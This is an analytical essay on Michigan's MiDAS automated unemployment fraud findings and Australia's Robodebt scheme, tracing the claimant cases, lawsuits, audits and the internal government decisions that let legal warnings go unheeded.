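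Khadija Cole, one of the claimants in *Cahoo*, received a notice in February 2015 about her benefits from the previous spring. It listed her wages as $733.45 and her overpayment as $362 for every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The overpayment totalled $4,706 over those thirteen weeks, and MiDAS added a penalty of $18,824. Income spreading produces identical earnings for every week of a quarter, and Cole argued that it had caused the finding. The figures suggest that the agency did not know what she had earned in any particular week. They do not show that she owed nothing, and during her bankruptcy she signed a judgment admitting fraud.

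Many people never saw the questionnaire because they had no reason to look for it. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped drawing benefits in June 2013. In May 2014, an examiner opened a fraud case against her and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer it, and in May 2015 the agency demanded $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo had agreed to check the account and admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but the email announcing the questionnaire was generic and did not mention the fraud accusation. Another claimant, Michelle Davison, testified that she had moved before her questionnaire arrived. The post office returned a later notice to the agency. She phoned the agency with a new address in December 2014, but it did not resend the questionnaire.

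It is sometimes hard to tell whether a person took part in a finding. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Kristen Mendyk, another claimant, but in the computer's log they were listed under "batch", the label for automatic steps. The log also showed the case passing through several stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The contractors argued that claimants whose cases a human had handled could not complain about automation. The district court disagreed, because staff had to apply the same logic trees as the computer. An examiner who followed the rules would also have found that a person who failed to reply had committed fraud.

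### The contractors' advice and the agency's choices

The agency used two main contractors to build MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting company, helped write the specification from 2010 and then managed the project. FAST Enterprises signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its existing tax software. The agency supplied the logic trees, and FAST turned them into code.

CSG advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. It also recommended spreading earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible information, a practice close to the one Australia adopted in Robodebt. Some of its other advice was more careful. CSG wanted the questionnaire to make clear that it concerned fraud, state the possible penalty, and correct any impression that replying was voluntary. It also suggested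 that MiDAS only recommend a decision, which an examiner would review.

The agency adopted income spreading but left out most of these protections. Its new questionnaire explained the accusation less well than the older form had, and it did not warn people that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding. The agency's specification, which CSG had helped to prepare, also required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". This requirement seems to conflict with CSG's advice about examiners. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that a jury could find both companies partly responsible.

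That ruling also describes how little legal scrutiny the fraud rules received. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency, led its policy group around the time of the launch. He testified that he had not personally reviewed the legality of certain forms or of income spreading. Susan Easton, whose team drafted the forms, said they went to the legal department. She could not recall anyone discussing whether they gave people due process, meaning proper notice of an accusation and a fair chance to answer it. CSG's chief executive said the state was responsible for legal compliance. FAST had promised to make its templates meet state and federal delivery requirements, but later said it had followed the agency's instructions.

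State law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. The judge thought a computer program was obviously not such a representative. In 1970, the US Supreme Court had held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that people on welfare were entitled to a hearing before the government stopped their payments.

### Who could have intervened before August 2015

The agency's director had the clearest opportunity to stop the automatic fraud findings. Sharon Moffett-Massey took over in April 2014, received updates on MiDAS every week or two, and could change its forms and rules. Geskey testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody had acted on his advice. It is unclear whether he gave it to Moffett-Massey, her predecessor Steve Arwood, or both. Moffett-Massey said that she had not known of any real problems with the system.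 Around August 2015, nearly two years after the launch, she had the automatic findings switched off because agency staff had told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often.

It is less clear what Governor Rick Snyder knew. *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*, a 2016 article in the newsletter of the Michigan AFL-CIO, a union federation, blamed decisions by the governor and his appointees but did not identify any decision about MiDAS that Snyder himself had made.

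State legislators took up the problem after the automatic findings had stopped. On 18 February 2016 the House Oversight and Ethics committee held a hearing on a bill by Representative Roger Victory, a Republican. The bill would have made the agency send a second notice by certified mail and have a person check that the claimant had broken the law on purpose. Several people whom the agency had accused testified. David Vela had moved after returning to work, and learned of a fraud finding only when the agency began taking money from his wages. It demanded more than $25,000. An administrative law judge eventually ruled in his favour at a hearing the agency did not attend.

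Vela's case began in 2012, before MiDAS existed, so the agency was already posting accusations to online accounts that people no longer used and treating people who did not reply as guilty. A legislator who had followed such complaints could have asked how the new system would handle them, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

The legislature also had a financial interest in the penalties. Michigan Public reported that in late 2016 it took $10 million from the fast-growing penalty fund to help balance the state budget. This happened too late to explain why legislators had not intervened earlier.

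Administrative law judges saw the errors soonest and, unlike the Dutch Council of State, usually ruled against the government. They upheld the agency in 8% of the fraud appeals that state auditors examined, compared with 21% of its other cases. The backlog of appeals rose to more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*. Deb Fragel, who represented claimants, told the station that advocates had warned the agency all along that its findings had no merit.

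The Michigan judges identified the fault that their Dutch counterparts missed, but they could reverse only the fraud finding in the case before them. Many claimants learned of the accusation after the 30-day appeal period had ended, so their cases never reached a judge. The agency was a party to every appeal and could have counted how many it lost.

A prompt appeal did not always stop the agency from collecting money. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time through the agency's website. The agency passed his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, with the dispute still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. It declared its findings void that September and returned the money.

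The Attorney General's office saw some of the cases when claimants went bankrupt. Its lawyers could file a complaint asking the bankruptcy court not to cancel a fraud debt along with the person's other debts. Doris Mitchell, who managed the agency's bankruptcy unit, testified that her staff assembled the files without checking whether the fraud finding was sound. They left the decision to sue to the Attorney General's lawyers. On 4 January 2017 the agency filed such a complaint against Cahoo. About a month later it reconsidered and reversed the fraud finding.

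### A federal warning after the switch-off

Federal rules require a public employee hired on merit to establish the facts of an unemployment claim and decide whether the claimant is eligible. The US Department of Labor began reviewing the practices of Michigan's unemployment agency around 2015. On 4 September an administrator emailed Moffett-Massey that every fraud finding needed a full investigation and that "the determination may not be made by an automated system".

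The agency had already switched off the automatic findings, but Moffett-Massey defended them. She replied that her staff had spent "countless hours" on the federal manuals and had found no substantive limit on automatic decisions. In November the department formally found that the practice had broken federal regulations. Geskey, who said he had advised against the system's logic trees, then drafted the agency's answer, which repeated that the rules contained no such limit.

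This exchange shows that federal officials could recognise the problem once they examined it, but it is unclear why they did not do so in 2013 or 2014. Moffett-Massey testified that automatic findings were unprecedented when Michigan introduced them, so the department may not have been looking for them. Its review later led the agency to reconsider old cases, including Mendyk's.

### The audits of 2016

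The Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Archive 2016* lists two relevant audits, one on MiDAS from February 2016 and one on services to claimants from that April. The *Cahoo* rulings date the Auditor General's report to June 2015, two months before the switch-off. The office's list is better evidence. The February audit also contained a graph of the appeals backlog through the summer of 2015, which would have been difficult to include in a report published that June.

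The 40-page February audit covered the appeal results, system security, access controls and staff training. The agency broadly agreed with the audit's findings and said it had already carried out or begun most of the recommendations. It also pointed out that nobody had breached the MiDAS servers. This was a reasonable response to the security findings, but it had no bearing on whether the fraud findings were correct.

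The April audit dealt more directly with what had gone wrong for claimants. FOX 17 reported that the auditors found the agency needed to gather more information before accusing people of fraud and to explain the accusations better. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that the problems with notice dated from 2014 and had prevented people from appealing in time.

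Auditors usually examine a past period, and these reports reached the public five to eight months after the agency stopped the practice. The project number of the April audit ends in 14, which may mean that the office had planned it by 2014. If so, the problem was partly how long the audit took. Earlier publication would not have stopped the fraud findings immediately, because state law gives an audited agency 60 days to submit a plan for complying with the recommendations.

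The auditors' 8% figure covered only fraud findings that had been appealed, and people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. The other 92% included cases that judges had dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency, so not everyone in that group had won outright. The 92% is commonly misread, including by Open Minds and the Michigan AFL-CIO, as the share of fraud findings that were wrong. The audit result was still alarming enough to justify checking the findings that nobody had appealed.

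### The agency's own review and Sander Levin's demands

In 2016 the agency checked some of the cases that MiDAS had flagged, and the 93% error rate comes from that review, not from the auditors. Open Minds reported that the system had wrongly accused at least 20,000 people. If that number comes from the same review, the agency must have checked at least roughly 21,500 cases, or about 40% of all those flagged. Its later review found a much lower error rate.

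Sander Levin, the Michigan congressman who had argued that the automatic findings broke federal law, responded to the 93% figure by demanding a review of every automatic finding. He also wanted a full audit of the penalty fund, and thought the $5.4 million in refunds was small compared with what the agency had collected. Agency spokesman Dave Murray replied, according to Michigan Public, that trained staff now investigated each case and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. His reply covered only new cases, but a settlement in federal court soon required the agency to review the old ones.

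### Zynda: a review of past findings

*Zynda v. Arwood* was a federal suit against agency officials, including Moffett-Massey's predecessor. The court ruled in 2016 that the state's fraud detection was flawed. It later approved a settlement, in effect by early 2017, in which the state agreed to suspend collection of debts from the automatic system and review the system's fraud findings.

Of the three lawsuits, *Zynda* did the most to correct the fraud findings. It led to the reversal of the finding against Cahoo. Davison, who had missed her deadline, appealed after the agency reviewed her case, and she won in May 2017. But the *Zynda* settlement did not decide who was to blame, and two other cases took up the question of compensation.

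### Bauserman: the state's liability

Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency in a state court for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The first dispute was over whether they had sued within the six months allowed. In 2017 the state Court of Appeals ruled that all three had sued too late.

The Michigan Supreme Court reversed most of that ruling in 2019. It held that the six months began when the state first took a person's property. If the period had started with the agency's notices of 3 December 2014, Bauserman's right to sue over the seizure of his tax refund would have expired on 3 June 2015, thirteen days before the agency took it.

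The court's rule still excluded many people. One of the three claimants, Karl Williams, had sued too late. For the class, the March 2015 cut-off barred claims from everyone from whom the agency had first taken money during MiDAS's initial seventeen months, when there was little public information to suggest that their cases were part of a wider problem.

The second dispute was whether the state could owe damages at all. No Michigan statute provided for them, and the agency argued that people could already appeal under the unemployment law. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote for the majority that people can seek damages from the state when it violates their constitutional rights, with two exceptions. They cannot do so if the constitution gives another branch of government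 the job of enforcing the right, or if another branch has already provided a remedy that protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would.

The majority found that neither exception applied. An appeal could correct a decision about someone's benefits, but these claimants were challenging the way the state had used MiDAS to take their property. The court also held that the state could be liable for what its employees did, whether or not they were following an official policy.

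Justice David Viviano, joined by Justice Brian Zahra, objected that only the legislature may create a right to damages. He argued that courts could order the government to stop a violation, but that the constitution did not let them invent a new way to claim money. Justice Elizabeth Clement would have kept an older test that weighed several factors, and would have refused damages under it. The Associated Press's *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022) described the majority's decision as breaking new ground.

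The court was deciding only whether the claimants' case could go ahead, so it did not rule that the state had violated their rights. The state agreed to the $20 million settlement that autumn, an average of under $7,000 for each of approximately 3,000 people before legal costs. After *Bauserman*, a Michigan agency that takes people's money in this way may still face a lawsuit even if it returns the money.

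### Cahoo: officials and contractors

In *Cahoo*, claimants sued nineteen agency employees and three contractors for damages over MiDAS. Officials in the United States have "qualified immunity" from such suits unless they violated a right that earlier court decisions had clearly established. The officials argued that no earlier case had dealt with a system like MiDAS.

In January 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected that defence for the time being and allowed the due process claim to proceed (*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, 2019). The judges relied on the claimants' allegation that the state had cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. Earlier cases plainly forbade this, and the use of a computer made no difference. The judges also rejected the attempt to blame the software, remarking that "MiDAS did not create itself".

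The case narrowed as the evidence came in. The district court refused to let it proceed as a class action, so the claimants could no longer represent everyone MiDAS had accused. In 2021 the judge dismissed the claims of Hyon Pak, who had received and answered the older, clearer questionnaires. He also dismissed the claims against three officials who had not helped create the forms or policies at issue. The claims against Moffett-Massey, Geskey, FAST and CSG remained.

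In June 2023 the appeals court granted Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity after all. According to its opinion on Justia, the claim had changed because the evidence showed that the four remaining claimants had already stopped drawing benefits when the agency accused them, so MiDAS had not cut off their payments. The state took their refunds or wages months or years later, after it had issued notices and offered them 30 days to object and several levels of appeal. No earlier decision clearly established that this was unconstitutional.

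The judges did not decide whether the notices had violated the claimants' rights, and one of the three dissented in part. Their reasoning depended on the circumstances of these four people. Anyone who had lost current benefits because of MiDAS would have had a stronger argument, but the case excluded them because a court had refused to allow a class action. The ruling gives future officials little warning, since a court can grant immunity without deciding whether officials did anything wrong.

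As private companies, the contractors could not claim qualified immunity. FAST instead argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. The district court rejected this defence in 2021, reasoning that it protects companies that relied on the law as it stood, and the law already required adequate notice. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending when the appeals court ruled in 2023.

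The state therefore paid compensation without a court finding that it had broken the law. The two senior officials did not have to pay the claimants in *Cahoo* anything, although they had been closer to the decisions than anyone else still in the case.

### The new law and the return of the auditors

In late 2016 the legislature approved a bill that wrote the agency's changes into law. Michigan now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, and the agency has three years to make a fraud finding instead of six. The ban would have made the automatic findings of 2013 to 2015 plainly illegal. But its value depends on the human reviewers, who would repeat the same mistakes if they still treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

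When the pandemic brought a surge of claims in spring 2020, the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS to pay people faster. The Auditor General later estimated that it had paid $10.2 billion to people who were or might have been ineligible, Bridge Michigan reported in 2023. Many people who had applied in good faith also suffered. In July 2021 the agency told about 700,000 people that they had to prove their eligibility again, and about 400,000 eventually received repayment waivers. In October 2021, Julia Dale became the agency's eleventh director in eleven years.

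Auditors now criticised the agency for being too lenient. In December 2023 they reported that it had paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). They also found that it had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time because it had programmed its software incorrectly. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that this might have cost the state $840 million in penalties.

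The Dutch Court of Audit had similarly pressed the tax office about money it should not have paid out. Both sets of auditors were doing their job, and the losses in Michigan were enormous. But an agency that hears mainly about missed fraud has a reason to make its software stricter, and Michigan's software had already wrongly accused thousands of people. The 2022 audit on claims, which Bridge Michigan described, partly addressed this risk by recommending better human intervention and warning that similar problems would continue in any new system without adequate controls.

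The agency had also been slow to improve its dealings with claimants. In February 2020 the Auditor General followed up the April 2016 audit and found that the agency was still mishandling telephone calls (Michigan Building Trades, *Hello?*, 2020). A call may be the quickest way for someone who has just received an unexplained accusation of fraud to find out what it means.

### Replacing MiDAS

In its December 2023 reply to the auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) blamed slow changes on the ageing MiDAS system and its dependence on the vendor. The agency had already chosen the consulting company Deloitte to build a replacement for $78 million. MiDAS had cost $47 million. They signed the contract on 28 April 2023 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023).

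The agency is introducing the new system, now called MiUI, in two parts. The first lets employers file wage reports and pay unemployment taxes, and the second handles claims and benefits. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system* (2025) scheduled the first part for 15 December 2025 and the second for summer 2026. It also promised "robust anti-fraud protections", which might mean better identity checks or a stricter version of what MiDAS did.

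Technical problems delayed the first part, according to *New MI Unemployment System Launch Delayed for Early 2026* (2026) by the small-business association NFIB. The agency then closed its online services for several days in February to prepare for a launch on the 23rd, as announced in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA closed 3 days next week for Presidents Day and system upgrade* (2026). The agency's later bulletin, *MiUI Unemployment Update*, confirmed that the tax functions were running. It no longer gave summer as the date for the benefits functions, which will take over handling claims from MiDAS, and said only that they would come "later in 2026".

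## Australia, 2014 to 2016: legal warnings that did not reach cabinet

Robodebt received more legal scrutiny before its approval than Michigan's fraud rules, which received little before the launch of MiDAS. Officials at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits law and policy, asked their lawyers about the scheme, and in December 2014 the lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with the law. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which wanted to run the scheme, received DSS's objections in writing a month later. Yet on 25 March 2015 a cabinet committee approved Robodebt on the understanding that it needed no new legislation.

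The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) reconstructed these months from thousands of documents and the testimony of more than 40 witnesses. The emails and drafts are more reliable than the testimony because the witnesses were recalling conversations from ten years earlier.

### Two departments, two views of the same idea

The idea came from the compliance branch of DHS. In April 2014 Jason Ryman, a director there, asked colleagues why they needed to verify income data from a trusted source, the tax office. He saw that they would have to make assumptions about "smoothing" income, as officials called averaging. In June he wrote that the Social Security Act was no barrier, citing a section that he believed allowed averaging. He thought the only obstacle was a departmental policy that averaging should be a last resort.

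In July a DHS lawyer raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts. He suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving a sum, but Ryman thought this would defeat the purpose. A member of Ryman's team said the consensus was that inaccurate debts were already a risk, and that reviews and appeals dealt with it.

By late October, DHS analysts had counted the 866,857 unexamined mismatches that Robodebt would later target. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for payment integrity, expected that pursuing them would save close to $1 billion over four years. In a test on the 2010–11 data, averaging produced a debt in 94% of cases. A planning document from December recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%, presumably compared with the usual fortnightly calculation. Before any minister saw the proposal, DHS therefore had evidence that averaging inflated the total,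 although this figure does not show how many individual debts would be wrong.

DSS officials heard about the idea at meetings in October. One later testified that she found it laughable, and another that it was so bad he wanted to swear, but neither objected at the time. On 7 November a DSS policy official advised colleagues that averaging "does not accord with legislation". He could not see how DHS could validly set a debt this way, and warned that DSS could not let such debts reach a tribunal. Murray Kimber, a DSS branch manager, told colleagues they would drop the idea and inform DHS once they had legal advice.

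DSS took from 31 October to 18 December to obtain that advice, a single sentence in which a DSS lawyer wrote that a debt based on smoothed income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". DSS managers soon put this more firmly, and in January one told his deputy secretary that the lawyers had confirmed that averaging did not accord with the law. The firmer version was closer to what the Solicitor-General advised in 2019. But nobody at DSS passed either version to DHS before Christmas, and by the new year a minister was asking for savings.

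### The minute of 12 February 2015

Scott Morrison became minister for social services on 23 December 2014. A week later he asked Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, for ways to strengthen the integrity of welfare spending. In a January interview he said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Withnell included the compliance branch's idea among the options for Morrison.

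In the first drafts of the minute, or briefing paper, DHS was open about what it wanted to do. A version sent to Marise Payne, the minister for human services, on 16 January described using an "income smoothing methodology" in place of the "cumbersome" fortnightly calculation. DHS warned that this would need a policy change and possibly a change in the law. DHS now estimated the savings at $1.2 billion, or about $1,400 for each of the 866,857 people.

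DSS sent its written objections on 20 January. Two days later Andrew Whitecross, a DSS branch manager, explained them to Withnell in a conference call. He said an average could not by itself prove that someone had received too much in a particular fortnight. It could help find discrepancies, but only among people who had been on benefits for the whole period covered by the tax record. That would have excluded anyone who had worked for half the year and claimed for the other half. Whitecross added that small discrepancies probably did not reflect misreporting and were not worth investigating.

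According to Whitecross, Withnell did not dispute these points but replied that DHS lacked the staff to collect the extra information, and that it would not save $1.2 billion if it left out small discrepancies and people who had claimed for only part of the period. The savings estimate therefore depended partly on pursuing the people for whom averaging was least reliable. Whitecross expected to hear no more of the proposal.

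That afternoon Withnell removed mentions of averaging and the need for legislation from the description of the proposal. DSS asked DHS to restore the legal warning. Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at DHS, thought some of DSS's comments were too forceful, and DSS toned them down. DSS also weakened a point that Whitecross had called "pretty fatal". The scheme was meant to recover money from past years, so a new law would have to apply retrospectively, which he did not think was possible. DSS told DHS only that "questions may arise" about applying a law retrospectively.

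DHS sent the minute to Morrison on 12 February. On page 2, DHS wrote that the work "could be undertaken under existing arrangements" and that changes to policy and law would strengthen it. On page 10, it reported DSS's advice that "legislative change would also be needed to implement this initiative". A minister who read page 2 first could have thought new legislation was optional. On 20 February, Morrison agreed that DHS should develop a package of budget proposals and keep working with DSS on possible changes to the law.

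### How the warning disappeared from the budget proposal

Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, testified that Golightly told her around 25 February that Morrison wanted to go ahead without legislation. Wilson replied that in that case DHS could not change how it calculated income. The evidence that Morrison wanted this is second-hand. Payne's notes of a phone call with Golightly on 2 February include the question "what can we do [without] having to legislate", so the idea had come up before Morrison received the minute.

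On 27 February Withnell and Scott Britton, Ryman's manager, met Kimber and Paul McBride, a more senior DSS official. Withnell told them that DHS had revised the proposal and would not use averaging to calculate debts. He admitted to both the Royal Commission and the NACC that he had said this, and McBride confirmed it. Britton said he did not hear Withnell say this and would have been surprised if he had, because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the proposal.

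After the meeting Withnell had his staff rewrite the budget proposal. They deleted an explanation that DHS would distribute the tax office's income figure equally over the period of employment, and replaced it with a sentence beginning "The new approach will not change how income is assessed". They also noted on the checklist at the end that the proposal needed no legislation. But the plan itself had not changed, and when DHS staff described the process for the pilot in April, they still intended to spread people's income evenly.

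| Document | What DHS wrote about averaging | What DHS wrote about new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Draft budget proposal, 12 December 2014 | It might use income smoothing | None needed |
| Draft minute sent to Payne, 16 January 2015 | It would use income smoothing | Possibly needed |
| Minute to Morrison, 12 February 2015 | No mention of averaging as such | Needed, according to DSS |
| Budget proposal from 27 February 2015 | It would not change how it assessed income | None needed |

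The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers. It did not refer him to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use key admissions from its investigation and the remaining evidence was too weak. The finding is well supported, since Withnell's account agrees with McBride's and with the changes to the draft.

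It is harder to understand why DSS officials believed him. Five weeks earlier, Withnell had told Whitecross that DHS could not afford to collect better information about each person's income. If DHS had really given up averaging, it would have needed many more staff or a much smaller target, but it still planned to pursue 866,857 people.

### The legal checklist

DHS completed the checklist itself. In the December draft, its staff marked that they had assessed the legal risk and that no legislation was needed. The NACC found no evidence that they had consulted any DHS lawyer about that draft.

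In January 2015 Ryman asked DHS's lawyers whether DHS could require people to respond online and whether it could apply the tax office's figures automatically if they did not. The lawyers answered those questions and did not discuss averaging. On 22 January a colleague drafted a further request, asking whether there was any obstacle to using averaged income. Ryman told her to hold it because he thought they were "very safe based on the policy advice we have to date". He had received DSS's objections the day before. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Ryman shared a colleague's reservations about the lack of policy and legal testing but felt pressed for time.

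In early March, the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law firm, considered whether the government had the constitutional power to spend money on the proposal. It concluded that "No legislation is required to authorise any of the spending". Whether DHS could lawfully calculate debts by averaging was a separate question. Ryman testified that he had understood the difference, but the NACC thought it possible that he and Britton had misread the advice. A minister skimming a checklist could easily have misread it too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that budget proposals keep the two questions separate.

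### Consultation between the departments

Holmes, the royal commissioner, thought it remarkable how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. This describes DHS better than DSS. DSS's lawyers gave written advice in December, February and March, but the department made the mistake of leaving the matter unresolved.

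Some DSS staff remained suspicious after the meeting of 27 February. On 2 March, one noted that the "NO" on the checklist did not match his understanding of the law. On 4 March, a DSS lawyer advised that at least some parts of the wider package would need legislation and that the government should prepare a bill. DSS officials sent their concerns to DHS through the departments' budget teams, partly because Ryman and Britton had no access to the secure email system. One message took three days to arrive, and another apparently never reached Ryman.

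Kimber also emailed Britton directly on 5 March, so these delays do not explain the outcome. He told Britton that the budget proposal had to indicate that legislation "will be required". Britton acknowledged the email, but DHS did not change the proposal. The NACC suggests that Britton and Ryman may simply have been confident that DSS was wrong.

Wilson testified that she had not seen the March legal advice. She read that DHS would not change how it assessed income, saw the "no" on the checklist, and concluded that DHS had dropped averaging. DSS therefore stopped objecting. On 24 March DSS sent DHS its own list of legal changes that the package might require, and the list included none for the income-matching scheme. Ryman took this to mean that DSS no longer thought the scheme needed legislation, which was part of the reason DHS kept averaging.

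Ryman's reading was convenient, but the proposal's wording allowed it. DHS already averaged income in some cases when it lacked better information. Someone who regarded this as normal practice could believe that the scheme would "not change how income is assessed". DSS officials, who had just heard from Withnell that there would be no averaging, took the same words as a promise.

### The costing and the summary for ministers

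The Department of Finance had to agree the costs and savings of budget proposals. Campbell cleared DHS's costing on the evening of 9 March, 46 minutes after her staff sent it to her. In January DSS had warned DHS that the $1.2 billion was an upper bound and recommended a lower figure.

The day before the committee met, McBride told colleagues that Finance did not support the package but the prime minister's department did. *Finance tried to kill robodebt go-live* (Bajkowski, 2022) reports that senior ministers had serious misgivings about the scheme's financial assumptions and about whether DHS's repeated compliance drives were good value. Ministers could weigh these sensible doubts against the promised savings, but a warning that the scheme was unlawful would have been much harder to set aside. Finance was not responsible for social security law, however, and the proposal gave it no reason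 to suspect a legal problem.

The prime minister's department also limited the proposal to three pages plus the checklist. Finance then prepared a "green brief" for the committee, which summarised each proposal and listed its cost and other departments' comments. The full proposals were attached, but the NACC found that ministers gave them little attention. In his own budget submission, Morrison described the package as a measure against fraud and overpayments. He wrote about another part of the package, a taskforce to "aggressively target" fraud in high-risk areas.

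Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee decided which proposals went into the budget. In the six to eight weeks before a budget, it met constantly, for four to six hours at a time. The package that contained Robodebt was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio. A six-hour meeting on those 51 alone would have allowed about seven minutes for each. Morrison testified that the responsible minister would usually be asked to comment, and that ministers would discuss the item and "then say yes or no".

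The committee met at 4 p.m. on 25 March 2015, with Morrison and Payne present, and approved the package. Campbell, Golightly and Withnell had briefed Payne that morning. DHS's talking points for the two ministers mentioned neither averaging nor legislation. Payne had received the draft that described both in January, but she was not one of the six people whom the Royal Commission referred to the NACC.

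### What DSS could have noticed before the launch

DHS piloted the scheme in 2015. Its draft report on the pilot, written that August, made clear that the scheme averaged income, but DHS does not appear to have shared the draft with DSS. The same month, the departments agreed that Britton would take McBride and Kimber through the new process, but this probably never happened.

In December 2015 the government extended the scheme to two more years of tax data and expected to save a further $1.3 billion. Wilson recalled that around this time Kimber asked her whether DSS should raise concerns with the minister, and she answered that the government wanted to go ahead. She testified that at the time she still believed DHS was not using averaging.

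DSS had better information by February 2016, when Withnell sent Kimber a paper for Christian Porter, who had succeeded Morrison as minister for social services in September 2015. The paper described using tax office data "as the primary evidence rather than just a trigger" for an investigation. The NACC thought that Kimber would surely have recognised averaging if he had read the paper, and that Wilson would at least have suspected averaging if she had read it carefully. Wilson could not remember seeing the paper. Porter marked the accompanying brief as noted and did not take up the offer of an in-person briefing from DHS.

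In May 2016 a DHS manager spoke to Kimber about a tribunal case in which DHS had to obtain someone's payslips. She later reported that DSS agreed the tax office's figures were "the true source of data", which contradicted DSS's own legal advice. Kimber did not recall the conversation, but the NACC concluded that by then he could have had no doubt that DHS averaged income whenever people failed to respond. Withnell's deception therefore helps explain why DSS let the proposal through in March 2015, but not why it raised no objection eighteen months later, when the full scheme began.

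Britton had meanwhile been resisting Golightly's demands to launch the scheme. The software was unfinished, the letters had problems, and many people could not easily deal with DHS online. DHS launched it in September 2016 while Britton was on leave. He began looking for another job and left the department in November.

### Did Morrison allow cabinet to be misled?

The Royal Commission found that Morrison had understood from the February minute that the scheme relied on averaging and that DSS considered new legislation necessary. The budget proposal was therefore a "complete reversal of the legal position without explanation". The Cabinet Handbook makes ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of what they put to cabinet. The Commission concluded that Morrison could not rely on the proposal without asking why DSS had apparently changed its position, and that he "allowed Cabinet to be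 misled because he did not make that obvious inquiry".

The New Daily (2023) reported that Morrison rejected the findings against him as wrong and unsubstantiated. Holmes did accept Morrison's evidence that his department should have advised him of potential legal problems.

The NACC considered the narrower question of whether Morrison had acted corruptly. It reasoned that the Handbook could not be used to decide whether he had been dishonest, because ministers must answer for their departments' mistakes even when they are not personally at fault. It found that he had not been corrupt and was entitled to rely on his departments.

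Both inquiries could be right about corruption and ministerial duty, but they disagree about whether Morrison could trust the proposal as it stood. In his favour, he had two departments to advise him, and neither told him that the legal problem remained. If he had asked for a scheme that needed no legislation, as Golightly told Wilson, he would have expected a proposal that didn't mention legislation, and might reasonably have assumed that officials had solved the problem.

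On the Royal Commission's account, a question from Morrison to Wilson might not have helped. The Commission thought she would have told him that DHS had apparently abandoned averaging. She believed this, although it was false, and the answer would have satisfied most ministers. Morrison would have had to go on to ask how DHS could deal with 866,857 people without averaging and still save about $1 billion.

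Even so, he had signed the minute less than five weeks before the committee met, and so had agreed to further work on changes to the law. He therefore had more reason to ask than the other ministers, who could only go by the papers. The NACC's conclusion that he was not dishonest is persuasive, but its view that he was entitled to rely on the departments is less so, because their advice in March contradicted what one of them had told him in February.

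### How old was averaging "as a last resort"?

The inquiries also disagree about what Morrison knew of earlier practice. He told the Royal Commission his officials had said that DHS had long averaged income data from the tax office when a person did not respond and there was no other evidence. The Royal Commission rejected this as untrue. The NACC gave more weight to the history and traced Australian benefit agencies' use of averaging back more than 30 years.

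This makes Morrison's account more plausible, since officials did have an existing practice to tell him about, but it does not prove that they told him. The Royal Commission rejected Morrison's evidence that averaging "as contemplated in the Executive Minute" was established practice, which is narrower than finding that averaging had never happened. *Minister Shorten Question Time transcript* records Shorten quoting this passage to parliament.

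Before Robodebt, officers were supposed to average a person's income only if their inquiries with the person and the employer left gaps. Under the new scheme, DHS would average it as soon as the person failed to give a satisfactory answer. Both departments could still call averaging a last resort, but DHS would do much less before using it.

The older practice may not have been lawful either. The NACC notes that it apparently caused few errors and few complaints. That may be because officers used it rarely, or because people did not know how DHS had calculated their debts. In June 2016, an official circulated DHS's staff instructions, which allowed staff to use an annual figure when every other attempt had failed. The instructions also warned that averaging would give the wrong result for someone who had worked only part of the year, and that DHS needed evidence of a legally recoverable debt.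 The NACC found it difficult to see how anyone could read them as support for averaging whenever a person failed to reply.

### Would independent legal advice have stopped it?

The NACC thought independent legal advice would very likely have prevented approval. The legal problem was clear enough that a DSS policy official had identified it within a week of being asked, and DSS's lawyers had reached a similar, more cautiously worded view. Advice from outside both departments would also have been harder for DHS to dismiss as another department's opinion, and ministers would have struggled to approve a scheme that their own lawyers had called unlawful.

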